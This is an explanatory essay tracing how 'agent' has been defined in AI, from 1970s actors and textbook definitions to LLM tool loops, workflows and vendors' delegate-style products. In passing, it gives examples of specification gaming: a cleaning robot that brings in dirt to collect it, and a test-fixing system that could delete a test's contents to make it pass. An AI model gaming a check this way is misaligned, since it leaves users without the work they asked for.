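# The disputed meaning of "agent" in artificial intelligence

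## What "agent" meant before language models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is at least something that acts. Researchers have used the word since the 1970s without agreeing on what else it implies. Since 2023 it has become the usual name for software in which a large language model carries out tasks, such as booking a table or repairing a program. People who learned the word earlier, or in another discipline, still understand it in the sense they learned.

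Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test in this program" into such a system. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. On its own, it takes in text, returns one output and stops, so it cannot open a file or run a test. Separate software, which engineers call the harness, does this. The harness sends the LLM the request and descriptions of the available functions. The LLM may return a tool call, a structured request that the harness run one of those functions, in this case the command that starts the tests. The harness runs the command, adds the resulting error message to the text and calls the LLM again. The next tool call may open the file named in the error message, the one after that may edit a line in the file, and a third may run the tests again. The harness stops when an output contains no tool call or the loop reaches some limit.

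The loop just described is unusual in its control flow, meaning the order in which a program's steps run and what decides it. A developer could have written a fixed order into the code: run the tests, pass the error to the LLM, apply the correction, and run the tests again. Instead, each output of the LLM determines whether a search, an edit or a test run comes next.

An engineer would probably call this an agent. In October 2025, Simon Willison settled on the meaning "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, a collection on his weblog. A reinforcement learning researcher, for whom the agent is the part of a system that chooses actions, might ask whether that part includes the harness. A lawyer would look for a principal, the person or body on whose behalf a delegate acts, and ask who authorised the change to the program. The three could read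 the same log of commands and disagree about what the agent was, or whether there was one.

### Acting in an environment

"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do, and in its most minimal sense in computing it means little more than something that acts. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the first indexed use in AI to a paper on programming, Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger's *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (1973). Its basic unit is the actor, described as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Everything in a computation is an actor, including functions, databases and numbers, and the only thing that happens is that actors receive messages. Adding two numbers, for example, means sending them to an actor that adds.

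1973 is a slightly odd date for the origin of the concept, because the paper by Hewitt and colleagues uses "actor" as its technical term and "agent" only to help the reader picture an actor. Even a number can be an actor, though it has nothing to sense and nothing to achieve. Actors also follow a script, whereas engineers now use "agent" mostly for systems whose steps nobody has scripted. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to current usage in wanting every actor to act for itself or pass the responsibility to another actor that would. But they were describing how messages travel through a program, where the delegation need not come from a person.

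The definition that AI students are most likely to have met comes from the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). *Intelligent Agents* counts something as an agent if we can see it as having sensors, which tell it about its environment, and effectors, with which it acts there. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and software uses strings of bits for both.

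They make this precise by describing an agent's behaviour as a function *f*: *P*\* → *A*. Here *P* is the set of things the agent can perceive, *P*\* is the set of all finite sequences of those percepts, and *A* is the set of actions open to the agent. Whatever the agent has perceived so far, the function gives its next action. (If the agent uses randomness, one has to repeat a sequence several times to learn its average behaviour.) The function does not specify the agent's inner workings. In one of their examples, the square-root key on a calculator, the percept is a positive number *x*, and the right action is to display a positive *z* whose square equals *x* to about 15 decimal places. A huge table of answers would implement this function, and so would a few lines of code that start with *z* = 1 and keep replacing *z* by *z* − (*z*² − *x*)/(2*z*) until the error is small enough.

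Russell and Norvig's examples of agents include some strange ones, such as a calculator key and even a clock, which perceives nothing. They offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Poole and Mackworth still take this broad view in the 2023 edition of their textbook. In its opening section, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, they list worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents and judge them solely by how they act.

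Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. The word then fails to distinguish a special kind of software. They reviewed ten published definitions, suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and proposed their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system within and part of an environment that senses and acts on that environment over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later.

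Franklin and Graesser tested their definition on a payroll program. The program reads input and produces output, but it is not an agent, because the cheques it prints do not normally alter what it reads next, and after one run it lies idle until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand usually fails for the same reasons, while one that watches the typing and corrects as it goes might pass. Whether something is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark. Even a thermostat or a bacterium passes every part of the test. Franklin and Graesser openly accepted the thermostat as an agent, on the grounds that any definition has such cases at its edges, and conceded that their class was too large to be useful without further divisions.

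Franklin and Graesser's definition still applies fairly well to LLMs three decades later. A single call to an LLM resembles the payroll program, because text goes in, text comes out, and the output returns to the network only if something else carries it back. Franklin and Graesser required that no other entity be needed to feed an agent its input or interpret its output, and the bare network fails that condition. The network and harness together come closer to meeting the definition, since an edit to the program changes the next test result and the loop keeps running until the job ends. Russell and Norvig would draw the boundary in the same place, since they define an agent as a program plus the "architecture" that feeds it percepts and carries out its choices. It is less clear whether the combined system has its own agenda. Franklin and Graesser allowed software to have goals that somebody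 else designed into it, but they did not discuss a general-purpose system that gets a new goal with each user's request.

To make this large class manageable, Franklin and Graesser sketched a taxonomy that divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones. It divides computational agents into software agents and artificial-life agents, and software agents into task-specific agents, entertainment agents and computer viruses. Below that level, they preferred to classify agents by their properties. In their scheme, every agent is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous. Some can also communicate, learn or move between machines, and some are "flexible", meaning that their actions are not scripted. Each added property defines a smaller class, so mobile agents that learn are a subclass of mobile agents. Flexibility was optional in 1996 but is now central to the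 engineer's definition of an agent.

Even with this definition, counting agents was awkward. Franklin and colleagues had built Sumpy, a program that maintained a Unix file system. One part moved through the directories, another compressed files, a third made backups and a fourth put the program to sleep when the machine was busy. Each part sensed and acted on its own and had a small agenda, so each qualified as an agent, as did Sumpy as a whole.

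### Acting for someone

Franklin and Graesser noticed that the definitions they had collected drew on two everyday uses of the word. An agent can be one who acts, or one who acts in place of another with permission. They built on the first use, reasoning that whoever acts in another's place also acts, which is true but leaves out permission. We can tell whether a thing senses and acts by watching it, but to tell whether it has permission, we have to know about its arrangement with somebody else. Their taxonomy includes the computer virus, which is an agent in the first sense even though the owner of the infected machine never gave it permission to act.

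The second use was already common in industry. Franklin and Graesser quote an IBM white paper that described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program, with some independence and some knowledge of the user's goals or desires. They asked whether "some" independence would include a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month. Lenny Foner, another of the writers they surveyed, required much more of an agent: it had to hold a dialogue with its user, be trustworthy, and cope gracefully when the two misunderstood each other. Both descriptions concern the agent's relationship with whoever it serves, and a program can have sensors and effectors without such a relationship.

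The idea of software agents predates the software itself. In a 1984 interview that Willison reproduces, Steve Jobs contrasted the computers of the day, which did what they were asked, with computers as "agents", which would seem to have a little person inside who anticipates what the user wants. He expected agents to mature by the early 1990s. *Intelligent Agents*, a survey by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), opens with a similar example, in which a researcher's digital assistant spots an email saying that a conference has accepted a paper, interrupts the researcher with the news, and starts looking into travel without being asked.

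That assistant shows a tension in the idea of acting for someone. It is useful because it goes beyond its instructions, and a person might reasonably object to it for the same reason. Some researchers of the period assumed that this problem would not arise. Wooldridge and Jennings list "benevolence" among their attributes, meaning the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so each will always try to do what it is asked. In the example of the failing test, benevolence would not settle much, because a developer who asked for a repaired test may or may not have agreed to changes in six other files.

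### Choosing by goals

The best-known attempt to put the various usages in order is the distinction that Wooldridge and Jennings drew between a weak and a stronger notion of agency. They considered the weak one relatively uncontentious. Under it an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
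- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it also takes the initiative, and so shows goal-directed behaviour.

A thermostat, which passed Franklin and Graesser's test, would fail this one because it doesn't communicate with anyone. The test-fixing system is harder to classify. It works without intervention between the request and the result, responds to error messages, and can report back in English. Whether it takes the initiative is less clear, because it did nothing until the developer asked but then took steps that nobody had specified.

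According to a 1999 textbook by Gerhard Weiss, quoted by Bent, autonomy was the one element on which people generally agreed, but they used the word in different senses. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and they note in a footnote that others use the term for freedom from immediate human control. Their clock example shows the difference. Suppose the maker knew that the owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The hands move without human intervention, so the clock meets the weak notion's requirement of autonomy. For Russell and Norvig it has no autonomy, because the adjustment depends on the maker's knowledge, not on anything the clock perceived.

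Under the stronger notion, an agent has the four weak properties, and its designers also either conceive of it or build it in terms normally applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The difference between these two options matters because anyone can check the code to see whether a program has an explicit store of beliefs, whereas an observer can choose to describe almost anything as having beliefs.

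Wooldridge and Jennings address this difficulty with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. We can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that believes we want current when we flick it and always supplies it. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is pointless because we understand the mechanism and can describe it more simply. They therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and some degree of rationality. Such a description needs at least one attitude about how the world is, such as belief, and at least one that guides action, such as desire or intention.

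This rules out the light switch, but if agents are the things we cannot describe more simply in another way, then whether something is an agent depends partly on who is describing it and how much they know. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in terms of intentions. They add, rightly it seems, that full knowledge of the mechanism does not always help. Somebody with a complete technical description of a computer would still not use it to explain why a menu appears after a click. Similarly, an engineer can print out every number in an LLM, but "It opened that file because the error message mentioned it" is still the explanation that people can use. That may be a good reason to talk this way, but it is weak evidence that the network contains anything like an intention.

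Russell and Norvig's chapter describes goals without assuming any psychology. It defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action expected to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what its makers built in. For a percept sequence *p* and built-in knowledge *K*, the agent takes the action *a* that maximizes E[*U* | *p*, *K*, *a*], the expected value of its score *U* on the performance measure. The measure is an outside observer's, and the agent need not represent it. A calculator's square-root key, for example, does very well on its measure but contains no description of it.

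The observer can choose a poor measure. Russell and Norvig warn that a clever cleaning robot scored by the dirt it collects will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. Similarly, if the test-fixing system is scored by whether the test passes, deleting the test's contents would earn full marks and so be rational by that measure, although it is not what the developer asked for.

Writers who agree that agents have goals may still disagree about where those goals are. For Russell and Norvig they are in the observer's standard, for Wooldridge and Jennings in the best available description of the system, and for Franklin and Graesser in the system's own agenda. In *Agents*, a section of their textbook's first edition, Poole and Mackworth do not require an agent to have goals. They count wind and gravity as agents because both act in an environment. They call agents purposive if they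 prefer some states of the world and act to bring them about, and they call all other agents nature. Treating a dog, for example, as purposive is a modelling assumption that may suit one application and not another.

### From "agent" to "agentic"

The adjective "agentic" spread through AI along with systems built on LLMs. Bent glosses it as "agent-like" and finds that people now use it interchangeably with "agent". The adjective allows for degrees, so people can call a system somewhat agentic without deciding whether it is an agent. Bent sees the beginnings of this sliding scale in Wooldridge and Jennings's weak and stronger notions of agency. But their stronger notion adds a different kind of requirement, that the system be described in terms of belief and intention, and a system does not meet it by having more autonomy or reacting faster.

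The adjective "agentic" has also come to describe how people work with these systems. By March 2026 Willison was using "agentic engineering" for developing software with the help of coding agents, and "agent-like" would make no sense as a substitute there. Bent avoids "agency" because in philosophy and sociology it refers to a capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework. Bent instead uses "agenticness" for the set of properties that technical writers mean.

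Two recent terms revive the distinction between acting well and acting for someone. Bent reports that Richard Whitt, writing for a nonprofit advocacy group in 2024, adopted OpenAI's term "agenticity" for the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. Whitt paired it with "agentiality", the degree to which the system is actually authorized to represent its user. A system that repaired a failing test unaided, in a program it had no permission to change, would rate high on agenticity and low on agentiality.

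## Agent as a language model that decides the next step

Many people who build LLM applications define an agent by what decides the program's next step, without reference to permission or belief. They call the program an agent if the LLM's output determines the sequence of steps while the program runs, and a workflow if a developer fixed the sequence in code. "Decides" need not refer to anything mental here, since the harness only finds the name of a function in the LLM's output and runs that function.

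The best argument for this definition is that it is useful to developers. Anyone who can read the code can see whether a program is an agent, without having to decide whether it has beliefs or takes the initiative. The answer affects most of the later work. A developer who wrote two possible paths can test both, but an LLM that picks one of three tools ten times in a row can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of tool calls, even before counting the files it might open or edit. Nobody can test all of those, so the developer has to restrict what the tools can do, log each run and cap the number of steps.

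### Four programs for one task

A developer might write any of these four programs, shown in simplified code, to handle the failing test from earlier. In the router, `correct_program` and `correct_test` stand for fixed chains like the one above it.

```
SINGLE CALL
error = run_tests()
show(llm("Suggest a correction for this error", error))

FIXED CHAIN
error = run_tests()
cause = llm("Find the cause of this error", error)
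patch = llm("Write a correction for this cause", cause)
apply(patch)
show(run_tests())

ROUTER
error = run_tests()
fault = llm("Is the fault in the program or in the test?", error)
if fault == "program": correct_program(error)
if fault == "test":    correct_test(error)

TOOL LOOP
history = ["Fix the failing test"]
repeat up to 50 times:
    output = llm(history, tools = [run_tests, read_file, edit_file])
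    if output contains no tool call: stop
    history = history + output + run(output.tool_call)
```

| Design | Who decides the next step | Who decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | The developer | The developer |
| Fixed chain | The developer | The developer |
| Router | The LLM, once, between two branches that the developer wrote | The developer |
| Tool loop | The LLM, in every round, among three tools that the developer supplied | The LLM, within the developer's limit of 50 rounds |

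Even in the fixed chain, the LLM finds the cause of the error and writes the whole correction, but its output does not affect the order of the steps. If the correction is wrong, the chain shows the new error and ends. In the tool loop, the same error goes back to the LLM, which may respond with another edit.

### Workflows and agents

The usual source for this distinction is Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that some customers used "agent" to mean fully autonomous systems that work for long periods with various tools, while others meant programs that follow a predefined workflow. The guide calls all of these "agentic systems" but distinguishes workflows, "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", from agents, "systems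 where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

Developers build both kinds from what the guide calls an augmented LLM, meaning an LLM with access to retrieval, tools and memory. The guide describes five patterns for combining such LLMs into workflows:

- prompt chaining: each call works on the output of the previous one, as when one call writes marketing copy and the next translates it, and code in between can check that the work is still on track;
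- routing: an LLM or an older kind of classifier sorts the input, and code sends it to a specialised process, so that refund requests go one way and technical questions another;
- parallelization: several calls run at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same task so that code can compare the attempts or count votes;
- orchestrator-workers: a central LLM breaks the task into parts, gives them to other LLMs and combines what they return;
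- evaluator-optimizer: one call produces a draft and another criticises it, and the two repeat until the draft is good enough.

The last two patterns, orchestrator and evaluator, fit the definition of a workflow rather badly. In the orchestrator pattern, the central LLM determines the subtasks from the input, so the developer does not know them in advance. Anthropic gives this as the main difference from parallelization. In one of the guide's examples of the evaluator pattern, the evaluating LLM decides whether another search is worthwhile, and so when to stop. It seems fair to call both patterns workflows anyway, because code still fixes the general shape of the process (divide, delegate, combine) and the LLM only fills it in. But this makes a workflow a program in which the developer fixed most of the control flow, with no exact threshold for "most".

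Anthropic has used the name "orchestrator-worker" for both a workflow and a multi-agent system. In June 2025 its engineers described Claude's Research feature, in which a lead LLM plans a search and creates other LLMs to carry out parts of it. Weber (2026) notes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the engineers called this design orchestrator-worker, the same name as the workflow pattern of six months earlier. They also called it a multi-agent system, and Willison quotes their definition of agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The two descriptions are compatible because each worker runs its own tool loop, searching and then rewriting its queries based on the results. But a developer who knew only the pattern's name could not tell whether a program built on it was a workflow or a multi-agent system.

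In the guide, an agent starts from a command or a discussion with the user, then plans and works on its own, and may return to the user for information or judgement. At each step it needs "ground truth" from the environment, such as a test result, to assess its progress. It stops when it completes the task or reaches a limit that the developer set. Anthropic also gives the word a much more modest meaning by describing agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

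Ground truth matters because errors compound. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and nothing repairs a failure, a three-step run succeeds about 94% of the time and a fifty-step run about 36%. An LLM that sees a failed test can often repair its mistake, so a real loop may do far better, but the developer cannot work out how much better by reading the code. The guide therefore recommends testing agents in isolated environments and using them only for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. It says a single well-prepared LLM call is enough for many applications. Developers may have trusted the guide partly because it came from a company that charges for LLM calls and had little commercial reason to say this.

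### Control flow and loops

Harrison Chase, whose company LangChain makes tools for building LLM applications, proposed a simpler definition six months before Anthropic's guide. In LangChain's *What is an agent?* (June 2024), he defined an agent as "a system that uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". He was less interested in which programs count as agents than in how "agentic" each one is, meaning how far an LLM decides what the system can do. He argued that the more the LLM decides, the more often developers must repeat their tests, because randomness accumulates, and the more they need to inspect intermediate steps and intervene during a run. These needs are real, though Chase's company sells software to meet them.

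LangChain still uses the definition. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, repeats it and breaks it down by asking who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and which steps are available. In the fixed chain above, the LLM decides only the outputs. In the tool loop, it also decides the next step, while the developer decides which steps are available by supplying only three tools. If one of those tools can run any shell command, the developer has less control over the available steps than it seems, because the LLM can write and run a new script.

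The LLM decides all three only at the top level of LangChain's scale, the "autonomous agent". The example given is Voyager, a system that learned skills in Minecraft, stored them and reused them. A program that loops until an LLM judges the work finished is a "state machine" on the scale in Chase's post, one level below. Anthropic treats this ordinary tool loop as the standard case of an agent.

The definition that now circulates most widely among programmers is probably that an agent runs tools in a loop. Josh Bickett posted a version of it, "An LLM in a loop with an objective", in November 2023. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, adopted the wording "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is the same cycle of tool calls and results as in the fourth program above, and Willison uses "to achieve a goal" to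 mean that the loop has a stopping condition.

"Goal" means much less here than it did for Wooldridge and Jennings. The program needs a stopping condition, but the definition does not specify whether anything inside the network represents the goal or prefers one outcome to another. Willison considered specifying that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some systems one LLM sets a goal for another. He also saw no need to require memory, since the record of earlier tool calls already serves as short-term memory and a developer can add long-term memory with more tools.

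### A router, a search tool and Code Interpreter

These three definitions disagree about whether the router above is an agent. Its LLM chooses the next step once, and everything after that follows paths the developer wrote. By Chase's definition it is an agent, though he admitted in the same post that people usually expect something more advanced and human-like. Anthropic classifies routing as a workflow instead, and Willison's definition also excludes the router because it has no loop. If the reason for the distinction is that developers can test fixed paths but not open-ended ones, Anthropic and Willison have the stronger position, because a developer can quickly test both paths of a two-branch router.

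A chatbot that can search the web is harder to classify, because a developer can build it in at least three ways. In the first, code runs a search for every question and pastes the results into the prompt. This is the original form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which, as Weber puts it, the LLM plays no part in retrieval. In the second, the LLM can request one search and must then answer. In the third, it can search, read the results, and search again with a better query, until it returns an answer without a tool call.

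Everyone would call the first a workflow, and the third is a tool loop with only one tool. The second falls between them. The LLM decides whether a search happens, which is a decision about control flow, but there is no loop, so Anthropic would probably class it as only an augmented LLM. Willison had seen people use "agents" for exactly this and wrote that it never felt right to him.

All three chatbots look the same to the user, who types a question, waits a moment and gets an answer with links. Even someone reading the log may not be able to tell the second from the third, since a chatbot that is free to search twenty times will often search once. The builders' definition depends on what the harness allows, so someone who has only watched the program run may be unable to apply it. This is odd, because Russell and Norvig defined "agent" entirely by what a system perceives and does. Builders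 have the code, so the difficulty matters mainly to people who have to classify a product from outside.

In October 2024 Willison, posting as simonw, said that he tests any proposed definition against ChatGPT Code Interpreter. In this feature, the LLM writes Python code, the harness runs it in an isolated environment, and the LLM receives the result. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, and the first attempt fails because a column has an unexpected name, the LLM can read the error message and try again. This is an LLM using a tool in a loop to achieve a goal, and Willison asked whether that was "agentic" enough.

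Code Interpreter is an agent by all three definitions, although OpenAI offered it as a feature of a chatbot. People who expect an agent to work unattended for hours, or to deal with the outside world, would disagree. Builders would reply that a loop of four rounds has the same design as a loop of four hundred and fails in similar ways. That is a good argument about the engineering but a weaker one about the consequences, because Code Interpreter works on copies of files in a closed environment, while the same loop with access to a company's email could do much more damage.

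### Whether builders now agree

Builders disagreed about the word long before LLMs. Carl Hewitt said that agent researchers are embarrassed when asked what an agent is, just as other AI researchers are when asked what intelligence is. Wooldridge reported the remark in a 1990s passage that Willison quotes.

On 7 October 2024 Willison asked his Twitter followers to define "agent" in 280 characters or less, and by his count he collected 211 definitions. In December he had an experimental version of Google's Gemini model sort the replies into 13 groups, and he published the result. The model gave nine quotations for "Tool-Using LLMs", eight for "Autonomous Goal-Oriented Systems", five for "LLM-Driven Control Flow" and four for "Acting on Behalf of a User". Other groups covered long-running processes, tasks with many steps, business uses and comparisons with other concepts.

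The count of 13 groups deserves little weight. Two of the groups, for vague definitions and for specific implementations, contain no quotations. Another collects replies that doubt whether a definition exists. The groups quote 56 replies in total, so they leave out roughly three quarters of the collection, and the number of quotations in a group does not show how common that view was. Some replies were not definitions, including one that only tagged another user and one that called an agent "a theoretical construct with infinite potential and zero real-world applications". The model put that joke in a group for simple or humorous replies, along with "LLM calls in a for loop" and "While loop around LLM call". Those two replies are close to the definition that Willison adopted eleven months later.

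The people who replied were also self-selected, since they followed a programmer who writes about LLMs and chose to answer. Their replies show that many meanings were in use among such people in late 2024, and the likes on the replies hint at how popular each meaning was. Chase's statement about control flow drew 158 likes. A reply from Dan Jeffries, whose company used "agent" for a system that completes long-running, open-ended tasks in the real world, drew 175.

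By September 2025 Willison believed that the situation had changed, because for some weeks he had used "agent" in conversation without having to define it. He limited the claim to "technical implementers" and expected others to keep talking about travel agents and replacements for staff. He named as the largest single source of confusion OpenAI, which describes agents as systems that do work for you independently. A month later he noticed that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was using the word for something like an employee or an intern.

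Some documents support him. In mid-2025, LangChain's *Workflows and Agents* quoted Anthropic's two definitions, with credit, although LangChain had its own definition. The 2026 version of LangChain's documentation keeps the distinction in shorter words. Weber's survey of 22 systems offers better evidence, because it compares names with designs. In products that vendors called copilots, an LLM typically picked one prepared function of an existing application, and the user confirmed or undid the result. When vendors switched to the name "agent", they tended to change the design too, so that the LLM planned a series of steps and the user saw only the outcome. GitHub, for example, said it chose "copilot" over "autopilot" because developers should review code before running it, and it later added an agent mode built on a loop. Weber found the same loop in the coding agents of four major providers.

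So the vendors' change of name was more than fashion, at least in these cases. However, Weber chose the systems as illustrations and was the only person to classify them, often from the vendors' own descriptions. Weber also defines an AI agent differently from the builders, as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. By this definition, the fixed chain for the failing test contains two agents, one to find the cause and one to write the correction, and the workflow connects them.

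Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a similarly broad definition in *Agent Lightning*, only a month before Willison announced his convergence. They work at Microsoft Research and are certainly technical implementers. Their software trains the LLMs inside existing agents, and for this purpose they describe an agent as "a software system that incorporates one or more LLM calls within its execution". They cite Anthropic's guide and expressly include workflows that follow predefined code paths. In their main worked example, an LLM writes a search query, a search tool returns passages, and an LLM writes the answer, always in that order. Anthropic would call this prompt chaining. Their description also covers the single call for the failing test.

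Luo and colleagues say they are not trying to introduce a new definition. A broad one suits them because their method works on recorded LLM calls, whatever code runs between them. They may simply have wanted a convenient word for everything their software could train. But most people choose a definition that suits their purpose, including Chase, who wanted to know how much supporting software a program needs.

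Vendors' documentation in 2026 is no more uniform. Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns* lists common patterns "for implementing AI agents", based on Anthropic's guide, and begins with prompt chaining. A reader who learned the word from that page would call a fixed chain an agent and think that Anthropic does too. Definitions also vary within a single company. In August 2025 LangChain's documentation described an agent as a system that uses an LLM to perceive its environment, make decisions and take actions to achieve goals, which is closer to the textbooks of the 1990s than to Chase's definition. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for business customers, still contrasts agents with workflows, but it also describes an agent as a "smart digital assistant" and compares it to a skilled employee.

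Toolkits for building LLM applications often use "agent" in another sense, which only programmers meet, for an object in the code that exists before anything has run. The documentation of PydanticAI, which Willison quoted in December 2024, describes an agent as a container for a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the LLM), some tools and, optionally, a required format for the result.

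Nearly all builders would call the tool loop an agent, and Willison is right that this makes conversation among them easier. But they have not agreed on what the word excludes. A listener who hears a colleague say "I'm building an agent" can assume a tool loop and will usually be close enough. That assumption is much less safe when a company says it has forty agents.

Reviews of the literature from 2025 and 2026 also report disagreement, although none counts how often builders use each meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, observe that researchers use "agent" for systems that call tools, systems that pursue an objective over many steps, and systems that adapt over time, and that these three kinds need different tests. A 2026 textbook they cite includes network optimisation in its definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists unsettled definitions first among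 its findings, and distinguishes writers who discuss agentic AI as a tool that pursues goals from those who discuss it as the agent of a principal.

Other reviewers have tried to merge the definitions. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) compiles a table of scholarly definitions and uses an LLM to unify them. *Mind The Gap* (2026) draws on the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and keeps the elements they most clearly agree on. Its definition requires an agentic system to perceive context, plan, act in several steps, adapt to human feedback and operate within "prescribed instructions and guardrails". On a literal reading, a system that broke out of its guardrails would no longer be agentic, which can't be what anyone intends. Merging definitions tends to turn features that vendors recommend into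 conditions for using the word.

The closest thing to a count of how many so-called agents choose their own next step is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It reports on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or piloted what they called agents, and on a survey of practitioners about 86 more such systems. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the system followed a predefined, structured workflow. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. This is weaker evidence that the systems followed fixed workflows, because a tool loop can also pause after ten steps, and the figure doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose those steps. The interviews suggest that most of these teams had built what Anthropic calls workflows. They did so deliberately, giving up some capability in exchange for a system they could control.

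Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional contacts, collected the data between April and November 2025, and warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each design is. Coding agents have spread since then, and the share of systems that run real tool loops may well have risen. Still, in the year Willison stopped asking people what they meant by "agent", engineers described their own working systems to other engineers, and four in five of those systems did not meet his definition.

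## Agent as a delegate that works for someone

A travel agent is an agent because she acts for her customers. Many people who sell or buy LLM products use the word in much the same way. To them, an agent is any system that does a task for a principal, who gives it some authority to act, regardless of its architecture. If a developer asks both the fixed chain from the previous section and the tool loop to repair a test, and allows both to change the program, they are equally delegates.

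This meaning suits buyers, who usually cannot read the code and mostly want to know which tasks they can stop doing themselves. But unlike the builders' definition, it implies that somebody has given the program permission to act and that somebody will answer for the result.

### OpenAI's definitions and products

The best-known definitions of this kind come from OpenAI. In January 2025 it released Operator, a system that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and returning clicks and keystrokes. At the launch, chief executive Sam Altman defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently", according to Willison's transcript. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), used almost the same words. That October, the press pack for OpenAI's developer conference gave the definition "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which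 Willison added to his collection as another vague definition.

Neither version mentions tools or a loop. They also differ slightly, since a dishwasher does work for its owner without acting on the owner's behalf, as a representative would. OpenAI may not have meant anything by the change.

Operator was less independent than these definitions suggest. It asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and it was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI had trained it to decline bank transactions. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work. However, human delegates have similar limits. A junior buyer may need a manager to sign the orders she fills in, but she still acts on the company's behalf.

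ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, fits the idea of a delegate fairly well. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a system with its own virtual computer that plans trips or edits spreadsheets, asks permission before making a purchase, and lets the user interrupt at any point. It is less clear whether the name refers to a model or to a whole system, including the software a model needs to click on anything. The launch post calls the product a "unified agentic system", while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety document published the same day, calls it "a new agentic model".

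The Agents SDK, a code library that OpenAI released in March 2025, fits this meaning much less well. As Willison noted in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, an "agent" there is a class, a template in code, that gives an LLM a system prompt and access to certain tools. The tools are optional, and the first example on the *Agents* page of the library's JavaScript documentation, a "Haiku Agent", has none. Its only instruction is to answer in haiku. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes simple chatbots and single-turn LLMs, so the Haiku Agent seems not to qualify.

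The practical guide has a similar problem with its first example, a "Weather agent" that talks to users about the weather and has one tool for looking it up. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* says that a question-answering chatbot is not an agent, even if it calls tools to find current information, because it cannot plan or adapt. Readers of the two guides could therefore disagree about whether the weather program is an agent. The business guide does call the term "still fuzzy".

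OpenAI still doesn't consistently define agents as acting for a user. The overview in its developer documentation describes agents as able to plan and complete tasks with tools, work with other agents and keep track of context, without mentioning a user they act for. But *Building agents*, an OpenAI beginners' course that recommends the company's latest models, still includes acting "on the user's behalf" in its definition. For the Agents API, a service launched in September 2026 that runs agents on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI uses "agent" for the model, instructions and tools, and "session" for the running instance that works on tasks, so a customer who delegates a job through the service is, strictly speaking, delegating it to a session.

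### Karpathy's intern and the "year of agents"

When Operator came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared 2025 "the year of agents", as Kowatek's *Meet OpenAI’s Operator, an AI agent that navigates the web for you* reports. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, said in an October interview that "the decade of agents" would be more accurate (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

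Karpathy said that people should think of an agent as something like an employee or an intern. He asked when Patel would prefer to give his employees' work to Claude or Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpathy said Patel could not do so yet because the systems were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly, and did not remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve, an estimate he based on intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in AI succeed or fail.

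Karpathy had also seen people attempt agents too early. At OpenAI he had worked on a system that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, much as Operator later did. It learned by trial and error, but random clicking succeeded too rarely for it to learn anything. He concluded that researchers had needed to build language models first.

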